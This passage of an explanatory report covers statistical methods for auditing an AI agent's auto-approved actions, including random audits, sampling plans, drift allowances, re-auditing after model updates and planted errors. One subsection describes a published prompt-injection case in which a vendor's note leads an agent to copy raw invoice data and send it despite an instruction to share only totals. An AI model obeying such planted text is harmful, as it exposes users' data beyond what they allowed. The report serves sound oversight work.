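| All at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

Adaptive sampling groups tax returns by predicted amount and draws more often from the groups with higher predictions. Every return has a known chance of being audited, and the estimate weights each audit result by the inverse of that chance. Audits chosen this way found over three times as much tax as purely random audits, and the estimate had almost no bias.

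Adaptive sampling gave very noisy estimates, however. Counting both bias and spread, its estimate for a single year was typically off by about 31%, compared with 19% for the greedy method and 10% for the greedy method plus a random tenth. The two greedy methods used a model to fill in the returns that nobody had audited, which makes the estimate steadier but doesn't guarantee that it is unbiased. Averaging over several years reduces noise but not bias, so the weighted estimates from adaptive sampling improve with time. Henderson and colleagues consider estimates that aren't guaranteed to be unbiased unacceptable for many public uses. A company that only wants to know whether an error rate is above 2% might reasonably prefer the steadier estimate, as long as it also has random audits to measure the model's error.

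The greedy method raised the most revenue, but its lead was small enough to be due to chance, so the study gives no evidence that random audits increase revenue. The greedy method also started with two years of random data, and the returns varied so much that its own choices still provided some exploration. The study does show that random audits cost an agency at most about 5% of revenue, and that without them its estimates for the whole population can be badly wrong.

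Random tax audits also burden the people being audited, a problem that doesn't arise when checking an agent. More than half of the audits found less than $200, so they put honest or nearly honest taxpayers through an examination.

### Random customs inspections

Customs data gives a more direct test of whether exploration improves later decisions. In *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection*, Kim, Mai and colleagues (2020) used import declarations from three African countries, which they call M, N and T. Officers in all three inspected nearly every shipment, so the researchers could simulate a much smaller inspection programme and still know what it missed.

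The simulated office started with a month of data, cut its inspections to 10% of shipments over the following weeks, and refitted its model every week. In one version, it always inspected the shipments that looked most likely to be fraudulent. In the other, it picked a tenth of its inspections (1% of all shipments) at random.

In country T, an office that made no random inspections ended up collecting 15.6% of the extra revenue that the best choice of inspections would have brought in. When it chose a tenth of its inspections at random, it collected 56.7%. The random inspections alone could have brought in only about 1% of the revenue, so nearly all of the gain came from better choices in the other nine-tenths. Random inspections made little difference in the other two countries, where the share rose from 59.6% to 61.5% in M and from 83.2% to 84.0% in N.

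Trade in country T changed during the period. Two countries were the main suppliers of one group of goods until 2017, when a third quickly took over. A model that selects only shipments resembling past fraud gets few labels for new trade like this. Kim and colleagues also tried replacing the random inspections with inspections of shipments that the model was unsure about, but the best of these methods raised the share in T only from 56.7% to 57.7%. Random selection also has the advantage that every shipment's chance of inspection is known.

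A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Customs Fraud Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (Mai, Hoang and colleagues, 2021), is less favourable to exploration. It adds a fourth country, C, and uses a different fraud model. It tests fixed shares of random inspections from zero to 100%, and an adaptive method that explores more when incoming shipments differ from recent ones and adjusts to its own results. Revenue is again given as a share of the maximum, averaged over the whole period.

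| Country | No exploration | Adaptive exploration | Best fixed random share |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 14% | 44% | 10% |
| C | 26% | 28% | 20% |
| M | 62% | 56% | None |
| N | 74% | 71% | None |

Mai and colleagues attribute the difference to how much trade patterns changed. They changed little in M and N, where exploring reduced an office's revenue by three to six percentage points and brought no benefit. In T, an office that did not explore lost 30 percentage points. In relative terms, the gap in T was even wider for importers the office had not dealt with before. With adaptive exploration, the office collected 13.2% of the possible revenue from them, about 12 times the 1.1% it collected without exploring. In country C, the benefit took about two years to appear, and until then the office would have had good reason to think random inspections were a waste.

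A customs office can't know in advance whether its country's trade will stay stable. Inspecting some shipments at random loses a little revenue if it does, but an office that never does this can lose most of its revenue if trade changes, and its records may not show why. This favours making a small share of inspections random by default, though four countries are too few to show how large that share should be elsewhere. Kim and colleagues wrote that many customs offices already set aside some random inspections to learn about new kinds of fraud.

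In the customs simulations, the researchers trained the model on random and targeted inspections together, without weighting them, and exploration still helped a great deal in country T. This is consistent with the result for insurers, because a flexible model can learn separate patterns for different goods and importers. The customs office also only had to rank shipments, and a ranking can be right even if every estimated probability is too high. The company in the running example compares an estimated error rate with a fixed threshold of 2%, so it needs the estimate itself to be right. To get that, it has to use weights or keep a separate estimate for each group.

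## How many audits are needed and how long their evidence lasts

Random audits give the company an unbiased estimate of the error rate among its auto-approved actions, but if the sample is small, the estimate can be far off by chance. Before relying on the estimate, the company should work out how high the true rate could plausibly be.

Suppose *n* random audits find no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%, which is

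1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend the 3/*n* rule to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication. By the same rule, 300 clean audits support the claim that fewer than 1% of actions are wrong. To show that the error rate is below the 2% break-even point, the company needs 149 clean audits.

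A type of action that is safe enough to auto-approve will often fail this test. If its true error rate is 1%, 149 audits have a 78% chance of finding at least one error. The company can allow a few errors, but it would then need a larger sample to keep the upper bound below 2%.

| Random audits | Most errors allowed | Chance that a type with a 1% error rate passes | Time at 20 audits a month |
|---|---|---|---|
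| 149 | 0 | 22% | 7½ months |
| 386 | 3 | 46% | 19 months |
| 1,000 | 12 | 79% | 50 months |

A 2% audit rate yields 20 audits a month if there are 1,000 actions and 2,000 if there are 100,000. At the higher volume, the largest sample would take about two weeks to collect. The number of audits needed doesn't depend on volume, so rare types of action are the hardest to clear. These figures assume that reviewers catch every error and that every action in the group has the same chance of an audit. If the chances were unequal, the company would have to weight the verdicts and calculate the bound differently.

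### Checking more than once

The 5% risk of error applies to a single test planned in advance. A type with an error rate of exactly 2% has a 5% chance of producing 149 clean audits. If it can be tested on up to ten fresh samples, the chance that it wrongly passes rises to 40%. Repeated windows of 50 let refunds out of review for the same reason.

Looking repeatedly at one growing sample causes the same problem. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) calls this "peeking" and explains that the final sample size then depends on the results. In an example from *Design-Based Confidence Sequences* (2022), the error rate of a procedure reaches 70% after 500 observations, although its nominal rate is 10%.

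The company can avoid this by fixing the sample size beforehand and looking once, or by using a confidence sequence. This is a series of intervals built so that there is, say, a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value, which lets the company stop whenever it likes. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) tests a method of this kind on 1,000 simulated surveys, checking the results after every 10 respondents. The ordinary test gave far too many false positives, while the new method's false-positive rate stayed below 5%.

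A third option is to divide the 5% among the planned checks. With ten checks, each gets 0.5%, and a clean sample needs 263 audits instead of 149.

Trying many thresholds has the same effect as checking many times. If the company tests 40 score thresholds on the same audits and adopts the most lenient one that passes, a lucky result at any of them can mislead it. Deng, whose framework for fraud operations lets software both approve and block payments, divides a total risk δ among all periods, thresholds and actions. With *J* thresholds for each of the two automated actions, every test in period *t* gets

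6δ / (π² *t*² · 2*J*).

The shares sum to at most δ because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6. If δ is 5% and there are 40 thresholds for each action, a 2% limit requires 390 clean audits in the first period and 846 in the hundredth. The risk allowed per test falls 10,000-fold between those periods, but the required number of audits only slightly more than doubles.

### Dodge's sampling plan

Factories faced a similar problem long before software agents existed. In 1943 Harold Dodge, a founder of statistical quality control, published a rule for switching between full inspection and random checks. He designed it for production in which separate items arrive one after another, which *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) calls "belt" production. *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes* (Hryniewicz, 2011) sets out the rule.

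1. Check every item until *i* in a row are free of defects.
2. Then check only a fraction *f* of items, chosen at random.
3. As soon as one of these checks finds a defect, go back to step 1.

If the true error rate is *p*, the share of items checked in the long run is

*F* = *f* / (*f* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *p*)ⁱ).

Inspectors correct the errors they find, so the share of all items that are wrong and get through is *p*(1 − *F*). Suppose the company applies the plan to its agent, with *i* = 57 and *f* = 1/10.

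| True error rate | Average length of full review | Average length of random checks | Share of actions checked | Share of actions wrong and unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 77 actions | 1,000 actions | 16% | 0.84% |
| 4% | 231 actions | 250 actions | 53% | 1.87% |
| 10% | 4,047 actions | 100 actions | 98% | 0.22% |

The last column peaks at about 1.9%, when the true error rate is 3.6%. At higher error rates, the plan is in full review so much of the time that fewer errors get through.

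Fifty-seven clean actions are weak evidence by themselves, because the upper bound on the rate of bad actions is still 5.1%. Continued random checks provide the protection, since they will eventually send a bad type of action back to full review.

The plan costs more than a company could pay if it knew the error rate, but less than it would pay if it guessed wrong. Suppose each review costs $1 and each uncaught error costs $50. At an error rate of 4%, the plan costs $1.47 per action, compared with $1 for reviewing everything and $2 for reviewing nothing. At an error rate of 1%, it costs 58 cents, compared with $1 for reviewing everything and 50 cents for reviewing nothing.

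Dodge's cap assumes that the error rate is stable. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that a different cap holds without this assumption, (1 − *f*)/(1 + *if*), which is 13.4% in the example. Reaching this cap would require every item to be perfect during full inspection and defective during random checks.

A sudden lasting rise in the error rate is more realistic. If 10% of cases are being audited at random when it happens, an average of nine errors get through before an audit finds one, however high the new error rate is. At a 2% audit rate, the average is 49 errors, which would cost the company $2,450.

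Returning to full inspection after a single defect can be disruptive, so a 1951 variant by Dodge and Torrey does so only if a second defect soon follows the first. Other plans reduce checking further after a long clean record. In an example log from the US military standard *MIL-STD-1916*, inspectors clear 116 welded parts in a row, then check one in 48. After 200 clean checks, they switch to one in 68. Production later triples, so they check one in 136, until they find a defect and go back to inspecting every part. They now need 228 good parts in a row before they can return to sampling.

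### Approve, review or block

Dodge's plan treats each verdict as immediate, but fraud verdicts often arrive late. Deng accounts for both this delay and the age of the evidence when deciding what to automate.

A fixed model gives each payment a fraud score between 0 and 1. Payments at or below a lower threshold are approved automatically, those at or above an upper threshold are blocked automatically, and analysts review the rest. Approvals and blocks have separate error limits. In most of the tests, at most 2% of approved payments may be fraudulent and at most 5% of blocked payments may be legitimate.

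The bank audits payments at random and uses a verdict only once it has arrived. For each possible threshold, it calculates an upper bound on the error rate, with the correction for repeated checks and multiple thresholds. It then adds an allowance for age and automates only if

upper bound from audits + *L* × average age of the verdicts ≤ risk limit,

where *L* is the largest rise in the error rate per period that the bank is prepared to assume. The bank picks the most extensive approval and blocking regions that pass. If none passes, or if the two regions overlap so that automatic blocking has to be switched off, the affected payments go to analysts.

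For example, Deng applied the rule on the first day of a test with online payments, when the bank had 6,643 usable audits, 85 of which (1.28%) had found fraud. A single ordinary test would have given an upper bound of about 1.5%, but the corrected bound was 1.906%. With *L* set to zero, this was just under the 2% limit, so the bank approved 2,777 of the day's 3,267 payments automatically and sent the other 490 to analysts, who also audited 308 of the approved ones. According to the complete labels, 1.48% of the approved payments were fraudulent.

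The verdicts were 15.2 days old on average, and the bound left only 0.094 percentage points to spare. If the bank had assumed that fraud could rise by more than about 0.006 points a day, this threshold would have failed, although a stricter one might have passed.

Collecting audits over a longer period makes the sample larger but the evidence older. Suppose the company with the AI agent gets 180 audits a month, waits a month for each verdict, and assumes that the error rate can rise by 0.1 percentage points a month. The table shows the best case, in which no audit finds an error and the company checks only once.

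| Months of audits used | Audits | Upper bound from audits | Allowance for age | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 1.65% | 0.10% | 1.75% |
| 3 | 540 | 0.55% | 0.20% | 0.75% |
| 6 | 1,080 | 0.28% | 0.35% | 0.63% |
| 12 | 2,160 | 0.14% | 0.65% | 0.79% |

Six months is the best choice here, and including older audits makes the total worse. The company has to choose the period before it sees the errors, because otherwise it could pick whichever period looked best. No number of audits is enough if the allowance alone reaches the risk limit.

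### Why the allowance is necessary

Deng proves that past audits can't guarantee anything about today's error rate unless the company assumes something about how things change. Any rule that bases its decisions on the records and sometimes auto-approves cases with unknown outcomes could be used in two worlds with identical records. In the first, all of today's auto-approvals are right, and in the second they are all wrong. The rule makes the same decisions in both because the records are the same, so its error rate is 0% in one and 100% in the other. No such rule can therefore guarantee a limit below 100% in both. More past audits would not help, because their results would also be the same in both worlds.

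A company can reasonably rule out the second world, because nobody expects an agent to go from perfect to useless overnight, but this assumption has to come from outside the audit records. Under Deng's rule, the company has to state the assumption as a number before it sees the audit errors.

It is difficult to choose how much change in risk to allow for between periods. When Deng tried to derive this allowance from earlier audits, the samples were so small that the typical upper limit on the change was 8 to 16 times the entire risk limit. In a separate simulation where the true risk was slightly above the limit, a bank that made no allowance for change wrongly authorised automation in up to 99.96% of cases. Allowing for half of the true change lowered that maximum to 61%, and allowing for all of it lowered it to 4%. An allowance of one and a half times the true change nearly eliminated these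 mistakes, but it also cut the share of safe cases that passed from 29.5% to 1.2%.

*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) avoids the assumption by offering a weaker guarantee, which controls the long-run share of errors that nobody audits. Its method reviews every action whose confidence score is below a threshold and spot-checks the others at random. An error found in a spot check raises the threshold, and an error found below the threshold lowers it. If the spot-check rate is 10% and the company accepts 10% of errors going unaudited, each rise is 80 times as large as each fall.

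The expected share that escapes differs from the target by at most

(1/η + 1/γ) / (expected number of errors),

where γ is the spot-check rate and η sets the size of the threshold's steps. This holds however the agent changes, as long as auditors are always right. It can take a long time to become useful, though. With η at 0.01 and γ at 10%, the company needs 2,200 errors before the guarantee comes within five percentage points of the target. At 130 errors a month, that takes nearly 17 months. A good long-run average also leaves room for a very bad month, so this method can't replace a limit on today's risk.

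### Tests on three datasets

Deng tested his framework on records of online payments, European card transactions and Bitcoin transactions. The public data included the true labels, so he simulated the random audits and a three-period delay before each verdict, without using real analysts.

| | Online payments (IEEE-CIS) | Card transactions (ULB) | Bitcoin (Elliptic++) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Length of a period** | One day | One hour | One time step in the dataset |
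| **Audit rate** | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| **Limit on fraud among approved cases** | 2% | 0.1% | 2% |
| **Automated, assuming no drift** | 84.4% | 67.4% | 81.3% |
| **Total review workload** | 24.1% | 46.0% | 43.1% |
| **Actual fraud among approved cases** | 1.38% | 0.013% | 1.93% |
| **Automated if risk may rise by 1% of the limit per period** | 53.0% | 40.5% | 73.8% |
| **Automated if it may rise by 2.5% of the limit per period** | 5.4% | 5.4% | 59.5% |

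Automation and workload add up to more than 100% because analysts also audit some automated cases. For online payments, they review the 15.6% of cases that the system does not automate and audit a tenth of the other 84.4%, so their workload is 24% of all cases.

Fraud among approved cases stayed below the limit overall, but not in every period. In the Bitcoin data, the error rate for an automated action exceeded its limit in about a fifth of the periods counted. The workload also varied widely. In half of the hourly results for card transactions, analysts had to review 34.6% of transactions or less, but in at least 5% they had to review all of them. A bank with only enough staff for the average workload would have had backlogs.

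Simpler thresholds, fixed in advance and given the same monitoring, needed less review than the framework for card transactions (29.1%) and Bitcoin (39.4%), and slightly more for online payments (26.3%). This is a fair comparison of review work when nothing is assumed to change, but it doesn't test the framework's main purpose, which is to withdraw automation when the evidence gets too old.

The last two rows of the table show that the results depend strongly on the assumed drift. For online payments, allowing for a daily drift of 2.5% of the limit, or only 0.05 percentage points, almost ends automation. In a test with synthetic bank account applications, 99.2% of applications remained automated with an allowance of 10% of the limit per month, although Deng had expected that allowance to stop all automation. The verdicts on these applications were only a month old, and the bound was far enough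 below the limit to leave room for the allowance. A bank therefore can't use the same drift figure in every case to decide when to return to full review.

Limiting the number of errors also does not limit the amount of money at risk. In the card data, fraud's share of the approved money was about three times its share of the approved transactions.

### Too few audits or too many

Auditing an automated case takes an analyst's time, but it provides evidence that could justify more automation later. Deng measured the total workload for online payments at four audit rates. The other columns in the table below are calculated from those totals.

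| Audit rate | Cases automated | Cases sent to analysts | Audits of automated cases | Total workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 76.8% | 23.2% | 3.8% | 27.0% |
| 10% | 85.3% | 14.7% | 8.5% | 23.2% |
| 20% | 88.1% | 11.9% | 17.6% | 29.5% |
| 30% | 89.1% | 10.9% | 26.7% | 37.6% |

Raising the audit rate from 5% to 10% adds 4.7 percentage points of audits but removes 8.5 points of ordinary review. Raising it from 10% to 20% adds 9.1 points of audits and removes only 2.8 points of ordinary review, because most of the payments that can be automated already are at the 10% rate.

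The best audit rate depends on the amount of traffic, the risk limit and the delay. With no delay, a 20% audit rate gave the lowest workload for both card and Bitcoin transactions. With a delay of three periods, low audit rates left nearly all of these transactions with analysts because there was too little evidence. Delay also reduced automation when the audit rate was fixed. At a 20% audit rate, automation of Bitcoin transactions fell from 75.3% with no delay to 42.4% with a delay of seven periods.

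### When the model changes

An allowance of 0.1 points a month covers gradual change. But the error rate can change suddenly when a company replaces the model behind its agent, and all earlier audits apply to the old model.

A model that is better on average may be worse at one type of action. Suppose the agent carries out equal numbers of refunds, file changes and messages, with error rates of 4%, 1% and 3%. If a new model's rates are 1%, 3% and 1%, the average falls from 2.7% to 1.7%. But file changes, which the company had rightly stopped reviewing, now need review.

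Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied cases that an old model got right and its successor got wrong. On one set of programming problems, the old models solved 121 to 296, depending on the update, and their successors failed 17 to 40 of those. No single warning sign, such as the new model's confidence, was best at predicting the failures across all tasks and updates. The models were small and are now old, but newer ones also regress. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) reports regression rates of 4.8% with one prompt and 11.5% with another between Gemini 2.5 Flash and version 3.5 as judges of search results. A company therefore can't rely on a confidence score to find the actions an update made worse, which is a reason to keep choosing audits at random.

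Old decisions can still be right after a model changes. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Skill Recertification Across Model Changes*, examined small programs that tell a model which part of a screen to inspect before clicking. They twice moved these programs from one Claude model to a larger one, and tested each move on two sets of tasks. No program clearly went from helpful to harmful or the reverse. In three of the four settings, keeping the old decisions about which programs to use worked as well as the best possible choice.

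That result is encouraging for companies that move to a larger model from the same provider. But Zhang and colleagues point out that their data did not include cases in which a decision should change, which are the cases that make retesting necessary. The programs' effects on accuracy also shifted by up to 11.5 percentage points in one set of tasks. A shift that large may not matter for a program that helps a great deal, but the same increase in an error rate just below a 2% threshold would put it far over the limit.

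Some published advice is much stricter. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending an agent whenever its model version changes, discarding the old baseline for its behaviour, and reinstating the agent only after a new validation. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026), which concerns industrial control systems, warns that cloud models may change without notice. It recommends recording the model's identifier with every decision and rerunning a set of recorded faults after each update. Without those identifiers, a company can't tell which of its audits describe the current model.

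Rerunning recorded cases takes little effort and can reveal a bad update before customers notice. For the company in the running example, the cases should come from random audits as well as ordinary reviews, or the test will leave out the actions that the old policy let through. Even then, the test shows only how the new model handles situations that arose under the old one, and the new model may create different ones.

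In Deng's framework, the company could treat replacing the model as a one-off jump. Suppose 540 clean audits of the old model gave an upper bound of 0.55%. If the new model could add at most one percentage point, the bound would rise to 1.55%, and auto-approval could continue. But the old audits don't support the one-point assumption. If the company has no other evidence for it, the count of usable audits goes back to zero.

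A 2% audit rate is then far too low. With 1,000 messages a month and a new model every three months, the company would complete only 60 audits of each model. Even if all 60 found no errors, the upper bound on the error rate would be 4.9%, so the company could never show that it was below 2%.

The company can solve this by returning to the first step of Dodge's plan after every replacement and reviewing every message for a while, so the agent can keep working. At 1,000 messages a month, 149 reviews take less than five days. A message type with a true error rate of 1% would probably fail that short test, but it would have a 79% chance of passing after a full month of reviews. That month of reviews would cost $1,000 and prevent about $500 in losses. If the company replaced the model every quarter, it would review at least a third of all messages, which is a good reason to replace the model less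 often or test each new one thoroughly before switching.

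## What random audits miss and what can supplement them

The audit calculations so far assume that auditors recognise every error they check and can judge each action by looking at it once, on its own. In practice, auditors miss some errors, and some harm appears only later or only across several actions. Random audits also seldom find the most damaging errors, because those errors are rare.

### Correcting for missed errors

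An auditor who notices half of the errors will record half of the true error rate, however many actions the company audits. The company can measure this detection rate by adding actions it knows to be wrong to the auditor's queue and counting how many the auditor catches. Dividing the recorded error rate by the detection rate then gives an estimate of the true rate.

Suppose reviewers audit 1,000 refunds and record 15 errors, or 1.5%. In the same weeks they catch 25 of 50 planted errors, which suggests they detect about half of all errors, so the corrected error rate is 3%. If each error loses $50, the company should expect to lose $1,500 on 1,000 unchecked refunds a month, not the $750 implied by the recorded rate. A $1 review by these reviewers prevents only 75 cents of losses on average. It would need to catch over two-thirds of the errors to be worth its cost.

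The correction also widens the margin of error. The recorded rate is uncertain by about plus or minus 0.75 percentage points. Dividing by one half doubles that margin, and the small number of planted errors adds a little more uncertainty, so the corrected rate is 3%, plus or minus 1.7 percentage points.

Reviewers can also mistake a correct action for an error. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain a formula from 1978 that allows for both kinds of mistake. If *r* is the recorded error rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the share of correct actions that reviewers wrongly record as errors, then

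true error rate = (*r* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*).

False alarms matter most when real errors are rare. In a survey Edwards and colleagues use as an example, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. An earlier study had found that the test detected 208 of 221 infections and wrongly flagged 1 of 32 uninfected people. Correcting for the test's errors lowers the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, mostly because the earlier study included only 32 uninfected people. The company has only 15 recorded errors, so it can largely avoid this problem by having a second person check each one.

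A low detection rate is harder to correct for. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when a checker barely distinguishes correct from incorrect answers. If reviewers noticed only 13.6% of errors, as Anthropic's testers did, each recorded error would represent more than seven actual errors.

An AI judge could audit far more actions than people can, but people would still have to measure its mistakes. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had eight AI models grade one another's exam answers to test whether using an AI judge saves human work. Even under ideal conditions, it would have required fewer human verdicts than auditing the answers directly for only 6 of 56 pairs of models on text questions, and for none on questions with images. One judge was right 84% of the time but would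 still have required four times as many human verdicts as a direct audit. When most answers are correct, a judge can have high accuracy by accepting nearly everything.

### Planted errors that differ from real ones

Dividing by the detection rate works only if planted errors are as hard to notice as real ones. Many airports have long tested security staff with planted errors, by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of passengers' bags. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 such images from one airport and judged 34% to contain a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario. In interviews, screeners had given the example of a gun lying on top of a small purse.

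Staff at that airport caught 88% of the planted weapons. If they caught every unrealistic one, their detection rate for the realistic ones was still about 82%. The same flaw would distort the refund estimate far more. If a third of the planted errors were obvious and reviewers caught them all, a 50% detection rate overall would mean 25% for realistic errors. The true error rate would then be about 6%, twice the corrected estimate.

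Real errors are the most realistic ones to plant, but the company's records mainly contain errors that reviewers noticed, which are probably easier to notice. The company should also plant errors that reviewers approved and customers later reported.

The frequency of errors also affects how well people detect them. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Auto-approved actions contain few errors, so people auditing them may miss more than people reviewing suspicious actions. The company should therefore measure detection during the audits themselves, keeping planted errors rare. A separate test in which half of the cases are wrong would overestimate the detection rate.

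Planting errors can also make reviewers more alert. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in 10% of ordinary trials. Adding extra trials that contained a T, each followed by feedback, improved detection in the ordinary trials. When there were two possible targets, the benefit for each depended on how often it appeared in the extra trials. So if a company plants only wrong amounts, its reviewers may get better at spotting wrong amounts but not wrong recipients. If it stops planting errors, the detection rate it measured may no longer apply.

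### Rare and severe harm

Suppose one auto-approved action in 10,000 destroys data worth $100,000. The average loss is $10 per action, ten times the cost of a review. With 9,000 auto-approved actions a month, such a loss happens about once a month. With 180 random audits a month, the company would wait more than four years on average for an audit to include one.

The company should require review of every action that could do serious harm, whatever its record, because running enough audits to justify skipping review is impractical. If a review costs $1 and an error would cost $100,000, review breaks even at an error rate of 0.001%, and it would take about 300,000 audits with no errors to show that the rate is lower than that. Audits can help the company decide how much potential harm should trigger mandatory review. If they show only that fewer than 1% of actions are wrong, a $1 review could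 still be worthwhile for any action where an error might cost more than $100.

This works when the company can recognise a dangerous action in advance. It can recognise deleting a database as dangerous, but probably not a routine message that leads to a lawsuit. Reviewers of dangerous actions will also see very few real errors, so planted errors are especially useful there.

### Errors with a shared cause

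Software often makes the same mistake repeatedly. Prove AI, a company that sells tools for overseeing AI systems, gives the example of a business that processes 40,000 invoices in a quarter, checks 200 and finds errors in three. If all three came from one vendor, the software may misread that vendor's layout every time and make almost no mistakes elsewhere.

If the business drew each invoice separately at random, three errors in 200 put the share of bad invoices between 0.3% and 4.3%, however the errors are grouped. Prove AI is therefore only partly right to conclude that such samples are weaker evidence than they appear. The average of 1.5% describes neither the faulty layout nor the others, and because all three errors come from one fault, they are weak evidence about how many new faults will appear next quarter.

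The sample loses information even about the average if auditors check whole batches. When they draw *n* actions in batches of *m*, the sample is worth roughly

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

separately drawn actions, where ρ runs from 0 if actions in a batch are unrelated to 1 if they are all right or all wrong together. Ten batches of 20 messages with ρ at 0.5 are worth about 19 separate messages, not 200.

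Random audits can also miss a small cluster. If the software misreads all 100 invoices from one vendor, a random sample of 200 out of 40,000 has a 39% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 400 has a 63% chance. Checking one invoice from every vendor is certain to find the fault if the auditor recognises it.

The company still needs to spread most of its audits in proportion to the volume of actions for a good overall estimate. Choi and colleagues compared ways of dividing 200 checks among an AI model's answers, grouped by the model's confidence. Dividing the checks in proportion to group size gave a typical error of 2.5 percentage points, compared with 4.6 when every group got the same number. A sensible plan is to guarantee each group a few checks, spread the rest by group size, and weight the results.

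When an audit finds an error, reviewers should look for others with the same cause. They should leave the results of that search out of the random sample, because including them would inflate the estimated error rate.

### Harm that appears late or across several actions

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". Malicious text in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so a person who sees only the final request has no reason to refuse it.

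Auditing single actions at random seldom exposes a problem that is visible only when two actions, such as copying data and then sending it, are seen together. At a 2% audit rate, the chance that both actions are selected is 1 in 2,500, and even then different people might check them. The company should draw whole tasks at random and show the auditor the user's original instructions. Each check will take longer, so the company will be able to do fewer of them.

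The extra information seems to help. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests, half of which were violations. The table shows how many violations the volunteers approved with each display.

| What the reviewer saw | Violations approved |
|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% |
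| The same facts, with the combined effect spelled out | 24.2% |

The advantage of spelling out the effect could be due to chance. The adjusted difference was 7.9 points, with an interval from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point deterioration. When a violation depended on a chain of steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 whether they saw the full log or the explanation. Reviewers miss many errors even with the best display, so planted tasks should include some whose steps are wrong only in combination.

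Other harm takes time to appear. A file change may look right until a quarterly report fails three months later. The company can recheck a random portion of its audited actions after three months. If the first checks found errors in 1% of actions and the later ones find errors in another 0.5%, it should multiply the error rate from its immediate checks by 1.5. The immediate checks still give early warnings, but the multiplier is based on how the agent behaved three months ago.

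### What each supplement must assume

Four other methods can fill some of the gaps, and each depends on an assumption that the company can't confirm from its ordinary reviews.

| Method | What it adds | What it must assume |
|---|---|---|
| **Incident reports** | Errors from every action, without any reviewing | The share of errors that come to light stays about the same |
| **Optimistic learning** | Checks where the estimate is uncertain | The agent's error rates do not change |
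| **Worst-case bounds** | A range for the error rate among unchecked actions | Similar actions have similar error rates |
| **Expiry dates** | A limit on how long a mistake can last | The error rate rises slowly, and renewal requires new evidence |

Incident reports are most useful for detecting problems quickly and for catching severe harm, which people tend to notice. In the earlier example with 1,000 refunds a month, customers reported 8 of the 40 errors, while auditing 2% of refunds would find about one. A sudden rise in errors or a new cluster of them will therefore usually show up first in the complaints.

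A fall in complaints is much less informative. Suppose 20 refunds a month are too small and 20 are too large, and customers complain about 8 of the small ones and none of the large ones. If an update halves the number that are too small and doubles the number that are too large, complaints fall from 8 to 4 while errors rise from 40 to 50.

### Giving uncertain cases the benefit of the doubt

Optimistic learning checks a case if the check might plausibly be worthwhile. In the running example, the company would compare the upper bound on the error rate with the 2% threshold, instead of comparing the estimate. After two errors in 200 messages, the estimate is 1% but the upper bound is about 3.1%. The company therefore keeps reviewing messages and will most likely discover that the true rate is 3%. It can still stop reviewing file changes after 15 errors in 1,200 reviews, because the upper bound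 is then just over 1.9%.

Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano use a margin of this kind for cases with many features. The margin is wide for cases unlike those already labelled and shrinks as labels for similar cases arrive. In 36 of 40 tests on ten datasets, their method lost less than a rule that accepted some cases at random. The tests measured decision quality, and the random rule used its best setting.

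A neural network has no simple formula for its margin. Pacchiano, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem*, get around this by retraining the network on invented labels. A bank would repeat this retraining.

1. Fit a network to the real repayment records.
2. Randomly pick some of the applicants whom the network would reject, and temporarily record them as having repaid.
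3. Train a copy of the network on the real and invented records together.
4. Lend to the applicants whom the copy accepts, and keep only their real outcomes for the next round.

If the bank has seen many similar applicants default, one invented repayment will hardly change the copy's prediction. If it has seen none, the copy is likely to accept the applicant, and the bank will then learn whether the applicant repays. On three datasets, the method matched or beat a greedy rule, random exploration and another method that favours uncertain cases. Among cases the original network rejected, the copy was three to five times as likely to accept those rejected wrongly as those rejected correctly.

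Pacchiano and colleagues prove that the total loss grows only logarithmically with time, but their proof assumes that the population does not change, that no case is too close to the cutoff, and that labels arrive immediately. An agent that changes every few months violates the first assumption, so the company would have to discard old labels or widen its margins after each update.

Optimistic learning also does not replace random audits for measuring errors. It chooses cases based on their predictions, so the resulting labels are still selected. It can improve the company's decisions, but it does not show how many errors remain among the actions the company never checks.

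### Preparing for the worst plausible labels

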